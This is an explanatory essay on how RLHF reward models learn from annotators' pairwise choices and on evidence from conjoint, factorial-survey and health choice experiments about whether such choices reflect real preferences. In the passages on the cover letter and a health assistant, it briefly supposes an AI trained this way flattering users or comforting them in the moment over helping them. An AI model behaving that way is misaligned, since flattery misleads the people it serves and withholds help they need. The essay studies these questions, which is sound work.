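# How far forced pairwise choices reveal real preferences for reward modeling

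## What does a pairwise comparison record, and what does a reward model learn from it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. People, usually paid, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those picks so that it can score any response. They then adjust the original system until its responses score well. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. Christiano and colleagues developed its modern form in 2017 on simulated robots and video games, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it in 2022 to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

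The people who compare the responses are called annotators, and the records of their choices are called preference data. Survey researchers and economists have used similar paired choices for decades, and have argued for about as long over what people's choices reveal about them. Following a single comparison from start to finish helps show where that argument applies to AI training.

### From a click to a dataset

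In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes asking two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in tidy rhyming couplets about a fish who finds new joys every day. The other rhymed more loosely and joked about goldfish's three-second memory. Neither contains a mistake that a fact-checker could find. Lambert asks readers which is better and leaves the question open. Suppose an annotator chooses the couplets.

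Projects handle these comparisons differently, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one pipeline in unusual detail. The team at NVIDIA collected and published about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judge each pair independently. Each person chooses one of six grades, from response 1 is much better to response 2 is much better, and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. Annotators can declare that neither response is valid, which removes the pair from the dataset, but they can't rate the two as equal. Anyone who accepts the pair has to favor one response, so this is very nearly a forced choice in the strict sense, which excludes "equal", "neither" and "both" as answers.

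The six grades become the numbers −3 to 3, without zero. The team keeps the three answers that agree most, discards the pair if those three lie more than two points apart, and otherwise rounds their average to a whole number. Suppose five annotators give the goldfish poems −2, −1, −1, 2 and 3. The team keeps the first three, which average −1.33, so the label becomes −1, meaning response 1 is slightly better. The label doesn't record that two people preferred the other poem, one of them by a wide margin. If there are only three annotators and they answer −1, 1 and 1, the average rounds to zero. The team leaves such ties out of reward model training, so this pair is excluded even though everyone chose a side and two of the three agreed.

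Other projects give annotators different answer options. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) let them answer "about the same". Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced the answers to a binary signal before training. The reward model typically receives a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

### From a dataset to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and a response into a single number. To fit that number to choices, developers need a rule that connects two scores with the probability of a pick. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of the two responses. Then:

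P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each win 50% of the time. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, and A's score must be higher than B's by ln 3, about 1.10. At 90%, the odds are nine to one and the difference is ln 9, about 2.20.

Training consists of choosing the model's parameters so that the recorded picks come out as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

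loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.29 if the chosen response is 1.10 ahead and rises to 1.39 if it is 1.10 behind. If 100 annotators compare the goldfish poems and 75 pick the couplets, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 1.10 gives the minimum, 0.56. A gap of 3 raises the average to 0.80, because the loss on the 25 contrary choices becomes much larger. The best-fitting gap is the one at which the predicted probability of choosing the couplets matches the observed 75%.

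Real datasets seldom have a hundred clicks on one pair, and training only on a single click for the couplets would push the gap up without limit. This doesn't happen because the same parameters also have to score tens of thousands of other pairs, including some slightly similar ones where the annotator chose the other way. Lambert writes that developers also tend to stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. So a reward model's 75% for the couplets is a guess about pairs of this sort, based on the choices of many annotators who never saw either poem.

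The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no predicted probability. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a response with that score may just be the better of two bad ones. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. So the comparisons don't determine whether a good poem about a goldfish should score above or below good tax advice.

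The score also doesn't show why the couplets won. At least three situations could produce the 75%. Each annotator might lean mildly towards couplets and pick them three times in four. Three quarters of the annotators might love couplets while the rest can't stand them. Or everyone might prefer the couplets, with a quarter of the clicks being slips that record the opposite of the person's preference, which Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) call swapping error in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. The fitted gap is 1.10 in every case. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotations are preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object that the frequency looks the same when the person has no view, or when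 the answer shifts with wording and presentation order.

A pairwise comparison also doesn't record how much the annotator cared about the choice. If 95% of annotators prefer the version of a poem without a typo, the reward gap is ln 19, about 2.94. A 75% split over two pieces of medical advice gives a gap of 1.10. The typo produces the larger gap because more annotators agree about it, and the formula measures agreement. A scale with grades such as "much better" recovers some of this information, and Wang and colleagues report that training with a scaled variant of the loss works better than training with the plain one. But an annotator can rate one poem much better than another without caring much which one she gets.

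### From a score to a trained system

In the last stage, the language model being trained writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Wang and colleagues used this method to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. No annotator looked at the responses used in this training. The reward model scored them by extrapolating from the earlier comparisons, so what those comparisons captured and what they missed both affect the scores.

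Human comparisons are only one source of reward today. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming, developers reward correct answers directly. In other cases, another AI model can compare responses or grade one against a written list of criteria. In the November 2026 text of his book, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI judgment costs less than a cent.

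Laboratories' own documents nonetheless show that they still use human judgments where programs can't check the responses. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can verify. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models whose training includes an RLHF stage, with a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. Some pairs came from human annotators, and the developers created others by having a strong model write bad responses on purpose. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on ByteDance's image-and-text model, describes annotators who compare several responses on a five-point scale after an existing reward model has ranked them as "initial guidance". This saves time, but it also means that annotators see a model's ranking before they give the judgments the exercise is meant to collect.

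Lambert says that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much of their preference data comes from people, but that the industry often regards human data as a major competitive advantage. Ghafouri and colleagues think preference-based training is still central to safety, personalization and evaluation.

### The survey researcher's version

Political scientists and market researchers run a more orderly version of the goldfish task called a conjoint experiment, in which people judge options whose attributes the researcher varies at random. A typical experiment presents two candidates for office, each described by a short list of attributes such as party, experience and position on taxes. The respondent picks one, and usually repeats this about five times with newly randomized candidates. Clayton and colleagues cite a count of some 14,000 surveys a year that use such designs.

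Researchers usually report the results as the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Following Hainmueller and colleagues (2014), *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the values those others can take. In the invented example below, which has two attributes, each cell gives the share of the time that respondents choose a candidate of that type over a random opponent.

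| Candidate's tax position | Incumbent | Newcomer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cut taxes | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Would raise taxes | 46% | 42% | 4 points |

If the researcher draws both tax positions equally often, the AMCE of incumbency is 8 points, the average of 12 and 4. No candidate in the table gains 8 points from being an incumbent, and a different mix of tax positions could change the AMCE even if every respondent's preferences stayed the same. Randomization gives incumbents and newcomers the same spread of tax positions and opponents, so the simple difference between their rates estimates the effect of incumbency alone.

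Clayton and colleagues prefer a version that analyzes whole contests. It compares how often people choose an incumbent over a newcomer with how often they choose the same party's candidate when the seat is open. They reason that picking one candidate and rejecting the other is a single piece of information, so analysts gain nothing by counting it twice. Choosing between the two goldfish poems also provides a single piece of information.

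Survey manuals tell researchers to avoid double-barreled questions, which demand one answer to two questions. Conjoint experiments break this rule deliberately, since voters and shoppers face bundles and have to trade one thing off against another. An annotator comparing AI responses also faces bundles, and judges meter, humor, length and cheerfulness with a single click.

But nobody randomizes the attributes of the poems. The couplets came from one model and the joke from another, and the two models also differ in other ways. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the two responses to a prompt always come from different models. If the model with neater formatting also gets more facts right, a tally of wins can't separate the two advantages. The options are also free text. A conjoint researcher knows the attributes because she wrote them, but somebody studying poems has to decide afterwards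 that "contains a joke" is an attribute, and may overlook the one that mattered. A reward model can learn to predict the winner without a list of attributes, but that doesn't help anyone find out what the annotators liked.

### Three things "real preference" can mean

Economists call a preference stated when they infer it from survey answers, and revealed when they infer it from choices with real effects, such as a vote, a purchase or a hire. An annotator's click is a choice, but it is closer to a survey answer, because she probably has no use for a goldfish poem and will never see either one again. Lambert describes image generators that offer the user several pictures and whose makers train on the selection. Those clicks are closer to revealed preferences, because the user wanted a picture and keeps the one she picked.

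Whether revealed preferences can show that stated ones are true depends on what we mean by a real preference. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot the cover letter she plans to send tomorrow. One response says the letter is excellent, and the other says the opening is weak and needs a rewrite.

Her choice when it counts is the response she acts on with the deadline a few hours off, which could well be the praise. On reflection, she endorses the response she would want to have followed after time to think, and plenty of people who enjoy praise would, on the whole, rather hear about the weak opening. The response that benefits her later is the one that gets her the interview. That may be the criticism, unless the suggested rewrite was worse than the original. This last meaning stretches the word "preference" a good deal, but it is close to what many people hope for when they speak of training AI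 on human preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a health assistant that learns to comfort patients in the moment instead of helping them over time, which only makes sense as a worry if benefit matters separately from what patients choose.

These meanings require different evidence. Records of votes and purchases are evidence of what people choose when the choice has consequences, but they provide very little evidence of what the same people would endorse after a week's thought. Sales figures also can't establish that a product benefited its buyers.

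The annotator's click doesn't clearly record any of the three. Lambert draws on a distinction between choice (what do I want?) and preference (is X better than Y?), and annotation projects generally ask the second question. An annotator can judge the criticism to be the better response and still want the praise for her own letter. She also works under instructions. Wang and colleagues told their coding annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style, so a click on the well-commented program may reflect the annotator's taste or NVIDIA's. Lambert lists as one of the field's open questions whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

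### What the pipeline takes for granted

Ghafouri and colleagues say the usual practice rests on three assumptions: the annotator has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

Each can fail for the goldfish poems. The annotator may have had no view on goldfish verse until she was asked to choose, and then formed one from whatever she noticed first. In several studies, including *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often failed to repeat their own choice. Or she may have had a view that the task distorted. Annotators often have to apply the word "helpful", which means informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third, so they can all answer carefully while measuring different things. In aggregation, rounding −1, 1 and 1 to a tie was a decision about how much weight to give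 a minority of one, and a different decision was possible.

Ghafouri and colleagues hold that the assumptions are still reasonable when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, have stable views before they are asked, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. Many comparisons probably meet these conditions, especially when one response is plainly better, such as a correct explanation compared with a garbled one. Choosing between two competent answers to a question about abortion, or about whether a grieving user should contact an estranged parent, is much harder, and the recorded choice deserves less trust.

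The assumption that the task captures a preference is the easiest of the three to check against outside evidence, because researchers can compare survey choices with records of what voters, employers and shoppers did.

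## Do paired-choice experiments predict what people do?

Such comparisons are hard to set up. An election result shows who won, but not whether voters liked the winner's tax plan, her voice or something in the local paper that researchers have no record of. To check a conjoint experiment's estimates, researchers need a behavioral benchmark (data on real decisions), and they need to know what the people deciding knew about each option. One such benchmark comes from Switzerland.

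### Voting on the neighbors

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on foreign residents' applications for citizenship. Voters got a leaflet that briefly described each applicant's sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and degree of integration. They then accepted or rejected the applicants one at a time in a secret ballot, and anyone with more yes than no votes became Swiss. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes as their benchmark in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. The leaflets gave them the same information about the applicants that voters had.

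In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 Swiss citizens, a random sample of the voting-age population in the same municipalities. Their analysis covers the respondents aged 30 or over who reported having voted in such referendums. Each person worked through ten screens of invented applicants whose seven attributes varied at random, and chance decided which of five formats the person got:

- one applicant in a short paragraph, which survey researchers call a vignette, to accept or reject;
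- one applicant in a table resembling a CV, to accept or reject;
- two applicants in paragraphs, to accept or reject separately;
- two applicants side by side in a table, to accept or reject separately;
- two applicants side by side in a table, of whom the respondent had to pick one.

Only the last of the five is a forced choice, and it is the closest to an annotator's task. The researchers later ran it again on students and staff of a large public university in Zurich.

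In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Rejection was 15 to 19 percentage points more likely for applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A good education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points, and sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference. A survey therefore had to reproduce many small effects and one large one that many people would be embarrassed to admit to.

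The table compares each format with the votes, with errors in percentage points across 21 attribute effects. For the last column, the researchers used each format's estimates to predict how often voters would reject each real applicant, then correlated the predictions with the actual share of "no" votes.

| Format | Mean error | Largest error | Effects significantly off | Respondents who accepted everyone | Correlation with real votes |
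|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in a table, free answers | 2 | 9 | 4 of 21 | 56% | 0.44 |
| Two in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 6 of 21 | not possible | 0.34 |
| Two in paragraphs, free answers | 3 | 15 | 4 of 21 | 63% | 0.29 |
| One in a table | 5 | 19 | 7 of 21 | 70% | 0.29 |
| One in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 9 of 21 | 72% | 0.26 |
| Forced choice, students and staff | 7 | 28 | 14 of 21 | not possible | 0.13 |
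| Estimates from the votes themselves | | | | | 0.58 |

The bottom row gives the upper limit, because its estimates were fitted to the votes themselves. They correlate with the votes at only 0.58 because seven attributes don't explain everything voters did. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in votes that the estimates account for, which is about 34% for those fitted to the votes, 19% for the best survey format and 12% for the forced choice.

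This study's well-known success came from a paired format that let people accept both applicants or reject both. The forced choice did worse, though not on every measure. It reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants very well, and its correlation with the votes was the second highest. But it overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points, and this one error made it the worst format in the main sample on a joint test of all 21 effects. Respondents who would happily accept both applicants still had to turn one away, and length of residence may have been a convenient reason. The forced choice's correlation of 0.34 is good enough for predicting which applicants do better, but anyone using it to learn what Swiss voters care about would find a large residence effect that doesn't appear in the votes.

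The forced choice predicted voters' behavior badly when students and staff took it. They penalized German applicants by 10 points and Austrians by 8 relative to the Dutch, and didn't penalize Turks or Yugoslavs at all. They may still have reported their own views accurately, and a referendum among Zurich students might have gone the same way, but there was no such referendum to check against. The comparison shows that the same task given to a different group of people can lead to different conclusions about voters. Hainmueller and colleagues didn't give the students the format with free answers, so it's unclear whether that would have brought their answers any closer to the voters' behavior.

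The single paragraph was the format most like the leaflets, yet it had the lowest correlation in the main sample and showed no origin effect distinguishable from zero. The researchers think this is because respondents were less engaged. Bored respondents can click "accept" on every screen, and 72% of those who saw single paragraphs accepted everyone, against 56% of those who saw two applicants in a table. Formats were assigned at random, so differences between the groups of respondents can't explain this gap. Respondents who saw two applicants on the screen also spent about 60% longer on the task, but didn't complain more about its length or difficulty.

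Blanket acceptance shrinks every attribute effect toward zero, because people who accept everyone react to no attribute. Even in the best format, only 44% of people rejected anyone, so an overall origin penalty of about 17 points must have been close to 40 points among them. Across formats, the origin effects shrink almost exactly as blanket acceptance rises, which fits the engagement account. The researchers say they didn't design the study to settle the cause. Accepting everyone can also be a sincere political position, and seeing a Dutch applicant next to a Turkish one may draw attention to origin even in people who were already concentrating.

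### Right about effects, wrong about levels

Even the best format badly underestimated the rejection rate for the real applicants, implying about 21% when the actual rate was 37%. No other format that let respondents freely accept or reject each applicant did better. The forced-choice format came closer only because picking one of two applicants fixes the rejection rate at 50%, whoever the applicants are.

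A survey can be wrong about how often people make a choice and still be right about how much one attribute affects it. Suppose, as an invented example, that voters reject 30% of Dutch applicants and 47% of Turkish ones, while survey respondents reject 12% and 29%. Respondents are 18 points more lenient toward both groups, so the effect of origin is 17 points in both the survey and the vote.

Uniform leniency would also cancel out in a reward model, which learns only the differences between scores. A developer can therefore tolerate errors in the absolute levels when comparing two answers, but not when setting a cutoff below which the system should show no answer.

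*What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* (Petzold and Wolbring, 2019) reports a small study that tests separately whether a survey predicts how often people do something and whether it predicts which factors influence them. Of 280 students at the University of Mannheim, half were randomly assigned to a survey and half to a real situation. Those in the real situation received an email, apparently sent to them by mistake, telling someone else that he had won a scholarship and had a month to accept it. The winner's name was German or Arabic, and the scholarship was either €897 a month or €100 for books. Those in the survey saw a picture of the same email and rated how likely they would be to reply and point out the mistake.

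In the survey, 66.5% said they definitely would help. In the field, 37.9% did, although some of the emails may have gone to spam folders. The attribute effects were more similar. The larger scholarship made people more willing to help in both groups, by 20 points in the field, and the name made no significant difference in either. But with 140 people in each group, the 20-point effect has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The similar results for the name are also weak evidence, because a study of this size could easily miss a 10-point penalty against the Arabic names.

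Health economists have tested this more than anyone else. In their discrete choice experiments, people choose between options such as two vaccines that differ in effectiveness and side effects, and can usually decline both. The researchers then predict who will take up a real offer. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six such studies. The predictions were correct for 88% of the people who took up the offer (sensitivity) but only 34% of those who declined (specificity).

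In a 2025 update, *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, Zhang, Ho and colleagues pooled ten studies and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%. A summary measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.81. However, much of the improvement comes from three studies by one Dutch research group. Without them, specificity falls back to 39%.

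High agreement can also be weak evidence when nearly everyone makes the same choice. In one of the Dutch studies, on bowel-cancer screening, the predictions were right for 513 of 568 people (90%). But 520 of the 568 took the test, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 92% of the time. The predictions were right for only three of the 48 people who declined. Another study from the group, on flu vaccination, is much stronger evidence because its predictions were right for 94% of the people who got the vaccine and 94% of those who didn't.

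The same caution applies to *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* (2025). Its predictions matched the choices of 73% to 74% of pregnant women, depending on the test. But 77% of the women had undergone screening or planned to, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have matched slightly more often, and those who planned to be screened might not have followed through. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), a choice experiment in Germany, predicted about as much uptake of bowel-cancer screening as people said they intended, but this compares one survey answer with another. Both figures were far above actual uptake in Germany, and the paper recommends using such experiments only to estimate relative differences in uptake.

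Most of this health research has limited bearing on reward models because it tests whether people will accept an option at all. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, 12 of which let respondents decline, and found none that tested whether people make the same trade-offs between attributes in life as in the survey. The most relevant exception is a Dutch study of hospital choice that gave patients no way to decline. The researchers predicted that 53.6% of cataract patients would choose a hospital known for its high quality of care, but 34.4% did. For breast cancer surgery, they predicted that 58.5% would choose the highest-quality hospital, but 21.7% did. Most of the breast cancer patients went to nearby hospitals instead.

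The survey answers put too much weight on quality and too little on distance, so they ranked the options wrongly, which is more worrying than getting a level wrong. When choosing a hospital, some patients may never have seen the quality ratings that the questionnaire showed them, or may have followed a doctor's suggestion. If the aim was to predict where patients go, a model trained on those answers would have learned to recommend the wrong hospital.

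Forcing the choice didn't always make predictions worse. Linley and Hughes asked members of the bodies that appraise new medicines in Wales to choose between pairs of medicines, then compared a model of forced choices with one that allowed more flexible answers. Both models correctly predicted 64% of the real decisions. The forced-choice model had higher sensitivity (68% against 64%) but lower specificity (55% against 64%). With about 40 respondents, the study was too small to be informative about small differences, but it found no sign of a large loss of accuracy.

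### When the effects fail too

A study of German employers is the most serious evidence against using surveys in this way. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) tested the factorial survey. In these surveys, which are closely related to conjoint experiments, people judge invented descriptions whose details vary at random. In 2022 the researchers applied for advertised apprenticeships at 3,002 companies, sending each a cover letter, CV and school certificate from one invented applicant, and recorded which applications led to an invitation. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to complete a survey about similar applicants, and 480 did.

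They varied two things that matter here: whether the applicant had a German or a Turkish name, and whether the applicant had only finished upper-secondary school or had gone on to college and dropped out. Education was meant to be the uncontroversial attribute, since no employer need be ashamed of caring about it.

| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants invited | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
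| Effect of having started college | +2.8 points, not significant | −5.0 points |

The survey got the overall rate of invitations nearly right but both effects wrong, the reverse of the Swiss pattern. The overall rate was close partly by luck, because the survey included some weaker applicants. The survey estimate for the Turkish name had a margin of error of only about 2 points, so a small sample can't explain why the 7-point penalty didn't appear.

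Forster and Neugebauer expected the survey to predict behavior better among employers who took their time, valued surveys, or scored low on a questionnaire about the tendency to give socially approved answers. None of these groups showed the penalty. Restricting the analysis to recruiters who alone decided on hiring, to those who found the profiles realistic, or to each recruiter's first profile didn't help either. The researchers concluded that factorial surveys are unsuited to studying hiring.

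Recruiters in their survey rated eight profiles one after another on a scale from 0% to 100%, then saw all eight on one page and decided whom to invite, with no limit on the number, so the survey didn't test forced pairwise choice. In Switzerland, too, the formats that missed most or all of the penalty for foreign origin were the single-profile ones, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. But if inattention were the whole explanation, the slowest and most conscientious German recruiters should have come closer to the field results, and they didn't.

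Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objects that the field and survey halves of the study were too different to compare. The field applicants had all finished upper-secondary school with average grades, and their parents did skilled work. The survey also included applicants with better or worse grades, richer or poorer families, or a lower school certificate. Only 310 of the 3,840 survey profiles, or 8%, matched the field applicants on these points, and recruiters saw most of those after seeing profiles that didn't match. When grades vary widely, they attract recruiters' attention and may leave less for the applicant's name.

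He also lists other differences. The survey used different names and photographs and shorter cover letters, and it left out the applicant's story about wanting to move back to their home town. Employers in the survey knew that researchers were watching and could identify them. Eight weeks earlier, many of them had invited a promising applicant who then turned them down or never replied.

Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that some of these differences come with the methods. A field experiment only works if employers don't know about it, whereas employers always know they are taking a survey. Reusing the same applicants in the survey would have revealed the field experiment to them. The researchers also couldn't control who else applied for the real jobs, so identical profiles would still have faced different competition. When they reran the survey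 analysis with controls for names and photographs, the effect of a Turkish name stayed at −0.1 or −0.2 points. They accept that the range of grades could matter, and that the result may not extend to other kinds of decision, especially those with little at stake.

The objection about photographs is fairly weak, because the researchers paired the same pictures with German and Turkish names. The objection about the range of applicants is stronger, and the available data can't settle it because only 38 of the profiles that recruiters saw first matched the field applicants. This second objection also applies to AI responses. If half the pairs in a batch contain a garbled answer, annotators will decide mostly on correctness, but the same people might care a good deal about tone when both answers are correct.

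Still, Pickett's argument gives little reason to rely on a survey for prediction. If a wider range of grades and an awareness of being studied are enough to make a 7-point penalty disappear, the survey has failed to predict behavior, even if the method itself is not at fault. Researchers rarely know in advance which differences between a survey and real life will matter.

### Norms, costs and missing information

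*When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* (Möller and Petzold, 2026), a conference abstract, reviews 16 validation studies on subjects from hiring to digital privacy. It sorts them by how strongly social norms favor one answer and how much the behavior demands of people. Where norms are weak or the behavior demands little, surveys often identify the right causes of behavior but overstate how common it is. Where norms are strong and the behavior demands a lot, as in hiring discrimination or companies' compliance with regulations, surveys tend to get the causes wrong too.

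The earlier paper by Petzold and Wolbring gives the reasoning behind this. Giving the approved answer in a survey requires no sacrifice. Answers therefore tend to match behavior when the approved act is almost as easy, as with replying to a stray email, but not when it requires money, time or risk. This fits studies in which people said they would hand in lost property, or employers said they would hire former offenders, but then did not.

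This account is sensible, but the cases were sorted after the results were known, and some are hard to place. Petzold and Wolbring put the Swiss referendums among the situations with few social expectations. Hainmueller and colleagues present the same referendums as a hard test because the subject was so sensitive, given that the Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin and respondents had strong reason to hide it. If both descriptions are defensible, the account can accommodate the Swiss success under either one. The German college result is a more direct problem. The survey did not find the right effect, although by this account it should have, because no strong norm forbids preferring one educational path to another.

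Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, offer an explanation that has nothing to do with shame. They write a person's evaluation of an option A as a weighted sum over its attributes:

V(A) = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_K u_K, with the weights α adding up to 1

Here u is how much the person likes each attribute, and α is how much that attribute counts in this decision. Suppose five attributes matter equally when somebody votes for a mayor, so each weight is 0.2. If a survey includes only two of them, each weight rises to 0.5, and changing one attribute moves the evaluation two and a half times as far. The estimate of that attribute's effect is then much too large, even when the respondent is honest and attentive.

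The weight people give an attribute can also shift with whatever stands out in a particular comparison. Fu and Li show that this can reverse which of two attributes matters more, or even the direction of an effect. They cite a study in which voters punished corruption in a survey but took no action when they learned that their own mayor was corrupt. In existing conjoint data and in new experiments, they found that an attribute's effect tends to shrink or even reverse as a survey adds attributes. These tests compare surveys with one another, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how far any survey's results are from actual behavior.

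On this view, the Swiss survey succeeded because the leaflet and the questionnaire contained almost the same information. That seems to be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The five formats produced very different results, even though all of them contained that information and the single paragraph presented it most faithfully.

### Does response annotation meet the conditions?

The evidence suggests seven conditions, listed below, under which paired choices predict behavior. Four of them depend largely on the Swiss study, and none of the studies involved people choosing between AI responses.

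| Condition | Main evidence | Response annotation |
|---|---|---|
| People see two options together | Swiss paired formats beat single profiles | Usually met |
| People can accept both or reject both | Swiss free answers beat the forced choice; no clear difference in Wales | Usually not met in full |
| The respondents resemble the people whose behavior is in question | Swiss voters against students and staff | Often not met |
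| The respondents are engaged | Blanket acceptance in Switzerland; effort made no difference in Germany | Varies by project |
| The task contains what people know when they decide | Swiss leaflets; Fu and Li | Met for the text, not for the user's situation |
| Nobody needs the absolute level, only the difference | Swiss votes, misdirected emails, health choices | Met for ranking, not for cutoffs |
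| The approved answer is cheap to act on, or there isn't one | Möller and Petzold's review | Depends on the prompt |

Annotation has an advantage over most surveys because annotators read the actual response, whereas a voter in a conjoint experiment gets only a few lines about a candidate. Since none of the text is missing, the inflated weights that Fu and Li describe are less of a danger. But annotators often lack the user's context. A user who asks for help with a program knows which version of the software she has, how much of the answer she already understands, and whether the code ran. An annotator without this information may favor a thorough explanation that the user would have skipped.

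The condition about respondents is harder to satisfy than it looks, because annotators can differ from users in two ways. They may have different tastes, as the Zurich students had different views on immigration. They may also share the users' tastes but be judging requests they would never have made. Recruiting a more representative group mainly helps with the first problem.

Answer options are easier to change, and some projects already let annotators call two responses about equal. In the Swiss experiment, the format that came closest to the votes let people accept both applicants. Pairs in which both responses are fine are at least as common as pairs of acceptable immigrants, and an annotator forced to pick one has to choose on some basis other than whether the responses are acceptable.

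Social norms hardly matter when annotators compare poems about a goldfish, but they do matter when annotators compare feedback on a cover letter. Most people would agree that honest criticism is better than flattery, and an annotator can choose the criticism without having to act on it, whereas the user who takes that advice has to rewrite her letter. For prompts like hers, evidence from hiring and hospital choice suggests that the annotator's choice may be a poor guide to what the user would do.

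## How much does it matter that nothing depends on the choice?

An annotator who compares two replies about a stranger's cover letter earns the same whichever she picks. The Swiss, German and Dutch validations can't isolate the effect of having nothing at stake, because their surveys also differed from real decisions in other ways, such as who answered or what people knew. Economists isolate it by having one group make choices on paper and another make the same choices with real money or goods at stake. The difference between their answers is called hypothetical bias. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, define it as the bias in a choice model's estimates from collecting data in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one.

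### Why stakes could change an answer

In the second part of that review, Haghani and colleagues collect the explanations that economists and psychologists have proposed, and find no consensus. The simplest explanation is that weighing several attributes against one another is tiring, and people have little reason to do it well when their answers don't affect them.

People may also want to look good, to the researcher or to themselves. The review describes an experiment by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter in which people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher, which involved no moral considerations.

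In a shopping survey, people can easily ignore a product's price because they don't have to pay it. When they compare AI responses, they can just as easily ignore the demands on the user, mainly the time a response takes, including the time needed to read a long answer.

Even a sincere, careful respondent can be wrong about her own preferences. Psychologists call one form of this error the hot-cold empathy gap, in which people who are calm predict badly what they will want when they are agitated. For example, an annotator may believe she would welcome blunt criticism of her application an hour before it is due, and be mistaken.

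Finally, some people answer strategically. Drivers who oppose a new toll road may reject every toll route in a survey, including routes they would use. Similarly, an annotator who finds chatbots preachy could always pick the less preachy response, even when it is worse, hoping to change the next model.

These causes affect a reward model differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat lack of effort as coin-flipping. Suppose an attentive annotator would pick response A with probability p, and a real annotator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Then:

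P(recorded pick is A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If an annotator picks A 90% of the time when she pays attention, but guesses at random on half the pairs, A wins 70% of the recorded picks. The Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. This kind of guessing never turns a majority into a minority, and collecting more data largely makes up for it. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If guessing caused all the noise, a 20% rate would mean annotators guessed on about 40% of pairs, because half of all guesses match the real preference by chance.

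The wish to look good is more harmful than carelessness because it can reverse the preference the reward model learns. Suppose 60% of people with a letter to send would use the reply that praises it, but only 30% of annotators choose that reply. The reward gap should be 0.41 in favor of praise, but the model learns a gap of 0.85 in favor of criticism. Hiring ten times as many annotators would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Carelessness can also reverse the preference if hurried annotators choose whatever looks better at a glance rather than choosing at random.

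### How large is the bias?

People tend to overstate what they would pay, but typically by less than the factor of two or three that economists long believed. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covered 28 studies that had used the same method to measure stated and actual payments. Across 83 observations, the median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, as when somebody says she would pay $13.50 and pays $10. A few extreme results, including one ratio of 25, raised the mean to 2.60. The bias also grew with the stated value. The paper's statistical model predicted almost none when people stated a value of $10, and a ratio of two when they stated $32.50.

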